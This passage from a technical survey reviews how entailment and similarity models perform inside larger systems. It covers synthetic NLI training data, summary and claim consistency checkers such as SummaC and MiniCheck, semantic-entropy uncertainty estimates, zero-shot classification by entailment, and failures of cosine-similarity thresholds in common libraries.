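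The 1.45-point gain from uncertain pairs was not statistically significant with five training runs. With 20 runs, the gain fell to 0.94 points but was significant. Nearly 80% of the 0.94-point gain came from one dataset, COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. The average gain on the other five hard sets was about 0.2 points, so the method may have helped with comparing causes and effects rather than difficult inference in general. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which were not available for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Command R.

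Synthetic data brought significant gains on the easier sets, but half of the gain from simple pairs came from SciTail, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 81.7%. GPT-4o-mini had scored 84.6% on SciTail before any fine-tuning, so the synthetic pairs mostly limited the harm from fine-tuning on SNLI there instead of adding a new ability. Matching the pairs' subject matter to the test set made no difference. Accuracy on MNLI's matched test was 87.8% with pairs written for MNLI's own genres and 87.9% with pairs on other subjects.

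Training on complex synthetic pairs significantly improved two of the three LLMs on both the hard and the easier test sets. Gemini gained 2.8 points on the hard sets and 2.2 on the easier ones. Command R lost 1.2 points on the hard sets and gained a non-significant 1.3 on the easier ones. It was also the only model not trained on its own synthetic data, because Stacey and colleagues saved time by giving it pairs written by GPT-4o-mini. Its different results may therefore be due to the model, the source of its data, or both.

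Checking the labels mattered most for the complex pairs. Without the requirement that all eight labels agree, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.6% on the hard sets instead of 60.9%, which is lower than its score after training on SNLI alone. Fine-tuning lowered both models' scores on the hard sets, and none of the replacements fully reversed the drop. GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.8% on those sets before fine-tuning and 61.1% at best afterwards, while Gemini averaged 76.9% before and 68.7% at best afterwards.

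## Entailment and similarity models inside larger systems

Entailment and similarity models now serve mostly as components of larger systems. For example, they may check a chatbot's answer against a source document or decide whether a stored answer fits a new question. Their inputs are articles, search results and machine-written text, which differ greatly from the pairs that crowd workers wrote for SNLI, so in effect every input is out-of-distribution. Tests in these settings measure the errors that affect users, but often don't show which part of the system caused them.

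When a model checks summaries for hallucinations, the reported rate combines the summariser's errors with the checker's. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which uses such a checker. On it, the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied text. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an unsupported claim, and a checker catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound summaries. The reported rate will be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

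### Checking a summary against its source

A summary is consistent with its source if the source entails it, so an NLI model should be able to check consistency by taking the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts went badly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which choosing summaries by their NLI scores could increase the number of errors. In another study it cites, NLI models reached 52% on a yes-or-no test of consistency, barely better than guessing.

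Laban and colleagues attributed the failures to the length of the input. NLI models learn mostly from single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They could also fail on shorter texts. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

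SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every combination. For this example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
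| **Highest** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, which is the strongest support for that summary sentence, and averages these scores. The result here is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67, and without the third summary sentence it would be 0.985. In a longer summary, one low score lowers the average less. If nine sentences scored 0.98 and one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.89, so a threshold that rejects the short summary could accept the long one. A second version learns from 10,000 artificial examples how to weigh all the scores in a column instead of using only the highest.

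The researchers tested the simple and trained versions of SummaC on six datasets of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 61.3% when given each document whole. The simple version of SummaC scored 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%.

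Different training data can also solve the problem. With the simple version, splitting both texts into sentences raised an MNLI-trained model's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. But a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting can also cause errors, because a summary sentence that combines two facts may not follow from any single sentence of the document. Using two document sentences at a time raised the scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

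### Checking what chatbots write

*TRUE* (2022) compared methods for checking consistency on a wider range of datasets. It recommended NLI models and methods that generate questions and compare the answers, though long inputs remained a challenge. According to *TrueTeacher* (2023), a model with 11 billion parameters fine-tuned on ANLI was one of the best performers on TRUE.

NLI training was less successful on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced. The benchmark combines ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim, and most of the claims came from recent language models. The table shows balanced accuracy (%).

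| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model from the TRUE study | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4 |
| SummaC, simple version | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9 |
| SummaC, trained version | 60 million | 381,000 | 62.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 75.3 |

The trained version of SummaC did worse here than the simple version, although it had done better on news summaries. MiniCheck-FT5 and the ANLI-trained checker both start from Flan-T5-Large, so the 13-point difference between them comes from their training data. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier models had got wrong.

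To make some of these examples, an LLM broke a claim into facts. For each fact, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For "The train is faster than the bus", the sentences might be "The train takes six hours" and "The bus takes nine hours". The LLM then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out. The two documents are nearly alike but have different labels, so word overlap is of little use in telling them apart.

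Small checkers are attractive because one answer can require many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words may contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the checker. Running the whole LLM-AggreFact test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4.

### Specialised checkers and general LLMs in 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims. Hobbs and Hinson report that, as of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max had the best published average, 79.5%. The top five systems were all "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. At least three of them have 27 billion parameters, so specialised checkers are no longer necessarily small.

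GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general LLM, also scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, describe this result as statistically indistinguishable from the best published one. In their test on a sample of 2,992 claims, the general LLM alone scored 79.6% and GauntletScore scored 80.0%, again too close to show that either is better. These averages give no clear reason to prefer either a specialised checker or a general LLM.

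Checkers with similar averages can make different errors. The table shows results on that sample for one of the decision models and the general LLM. Hobbs and Hinson don't name either model. The last two columns apply each model's rates to 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged, of 950 | Unsupported claims missed, of 50 |
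|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 78.7% | 89.5% | 67.8% | 100 | 16 |
| General LLM | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.5% | 193 | 10 |

The LLM misses six fewer unsupported claims but wrongly flags 93 more supported ones. Which checker is better depends on whether a missed error is worse than an unnecessary review.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar pattern on 495 claims. The decision model Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev. Sending Astra only the claims on which Jev was least confident gave about the same accuracy as using Astra for everything, at a third of the cost. But sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence did not measurably help choose which claims to recheck.

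Long documents remain difficult. On one dataset of full-length news articles, the decision model in the table caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore, which checks the parts of a claim separately, caught 33. It was right on 15 summaries that the decision model got wrong, and eight of those correct answers depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. On a sample from this dataset, the general LLM scored 75.0% without any splitting, compared with 77.1% for GauntletScore. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the decision model, often because it rejected fair paraphrases.

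GauntletScore stores the result of every step, so Hobbs and Hinson could trace some errors to a particular part of the system, which they could not have done from the final score alone. For example, a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

Some apparent model errors are due to faulty benchmark labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

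Seo and colleagues' method may have favoured LLMs, however. People re-examined an example only if at least one of four LLMs had disagreed with its label and three LLM judges had approved of the reasoning. Wrong labels that all four LLMs agreed with therefore stayed in the data, and corrections could only move labels towards an LLM's answer. Seo and colleagues left those four LLMs out of the ranking, but the LLMs they did rank may have similar tendencies.

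### Measuring uncertainty by grouping answers

An NLI model can also help detect errors when there is no source to check against. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask an LLM the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a common procedure, in which the NLI model compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.

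Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simple form given in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), if p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Dividing H by ln k, where k is the number of answers, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the question is when a museum opened, and an LLM gives these five answers:

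1. "The museum opened in 1931."
2. "The museum first opened its doors in 1931."
3. "The year the museum opened was 1931."
4. "It was in 1931 that the museum welcomed its first visitors."
5. "The museum opened in 1913."

The first four form one group and the fifth forms another, so the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50. One wrong entailment decision changes the entropy considerably.

| Entailment decisions | Group sizes | Entropy | Entropy / ln 5 |
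|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Answer 4 wrongly kept apart | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Answer 5 wrongly merged with the rest | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong split makes the LLM look more uncertain than it is, and a wrong merge makes it look less uncertain. An NLI model that relies on word overlap could wrongly merge answer 5 with answer 1, because four of answer 5's five words also occur in answer 1. It could also wrongly split answer 4 from answer 1, because they share only four of answer 4's eleven words.

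Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy identifies wrong answers, using the AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers.

They also give an example in which strict two-way entailment is the wrong test. When asked when a television service was launched, an LLM sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method treated them as different answers and reported uncertainty. The NLI model made no mistake, but the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.

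Other studies have checked the grouping directly:

- *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found it 94% accurate. Most of the errors were wrong splits between different ways of saying "I don't know".
- *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with human ones. Pairwise agreement was 0.85 to 0.89 for an NLI model, 0.80 to 0.84 for an LLM and 0.79 to 0.82 for a method that uses embeddings.
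- *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong.

Even a low error rate per comparison can affect many questions. If ten answers all mean the same thing, each of the nine comparisons with the first answer might have a 5% chance of wrongly separating the two. If the errors are independent, at least one wrong split will occur for 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, of such questions.

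*Anchor and Check* also measured how the entailment step affects the final result. On two sets of questions with short answers, it replaced exact text matching with a small NLI model and left the rest of the system unchanged. The AUC of every method that relies on agreement between answers fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The result may not apply to stronger NLI models or to longer answers, which can be phrased in many more ways.

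Semantic entropy can also fail when the grouping is perfect, because an LLM that repeats the same misconception every time produces a single group and an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such consistent errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026), which combines semantic entropy with other signals, reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. A low AUC does not show whether the NLI model grouped the answers badly or the LLM was consistently wrong.

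### Classifying text by entailment

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed using NLI models to sort texts into categories that have no training examples. The text is the premise, and each category becomes a hypothesis, such as "This text is about sports" or "This text is about politics". The text is assigned to the category whose hypothesis gets the highest entailment probability. Developers can add a category just by writing another hypothesis.

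Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) found in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* that the performance of standard BERT-based NLI models varied hugely across classification datasets. BERT without NLI training could do about as well as BERT fine-tuned on NLI. Good results on zero-shot classification are therefore weak evidence that a model is using what it learned about entailment. Ma and colleagues suspected that the models relied heavily on superficial word patterns, and their attempts to make the models more robust mostly failed.

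The task also differs from ordinary NLI because a hypothesis such as "This text is about sports" describes the premise itself, whereas hypotheses in SNLI describe the scene in the premise. A model could often choose the right category by associating "goal" and "referee" with "sports", without testing whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

*LIME* (2022) reports that self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled text, largely reduces the robustness problem. Self-training adapts the model to the texts it has to classify, much as TSDAE adapts an embedding model to a new field, so the result does not show that the original NLI model generalises.

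### Similarity thresholds in use

A search system may use a cosine threshold to discard duplicate documents, a chatbot may use one to decide when to reuse a stored answer, and an evaluation program may use one to decide whether an answer matches a reference. Frias's overlap-matched study included two such checks from widely used software libraries, with their default thresholds and nine encoder configurations.

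A LlamaIndex answer grader with a similarity threshold of 0.8 accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. A LangChain filter removes documents as redundant at a similarity threshold of 0.95. In 20% to 90% of cases, it dropped the document that disagreed with another. In a real search system, this could remove the only source that contradicts a false claim.

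A typical similarity threshold for reusing stored answers is 0.8. "How do I turn on two-factor login?" and "How do I turn off two-factor login?" differ by one word, so a system with this threshold could easily give the stored answer to one in reply to the other.

Frias's pairs include many deliberate reversals, which may be much rarer in the texts a working system receives. The error rates therefore show how well these checks handle reversals, not how often users get a wrong result. The developers' own tests would not have revealed the problem, because none of the four test suites Frias examined contained two texts with similar wording and opposite meanings.

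Choosing a different fixed threshold does not solve the problem, because the best thresholds for pairs with high and low word overlap differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26). Frias also tried a program that divides a text where its meaning changes and sets its own threshold for each text. The program missed all 20 reversals with every encoder.
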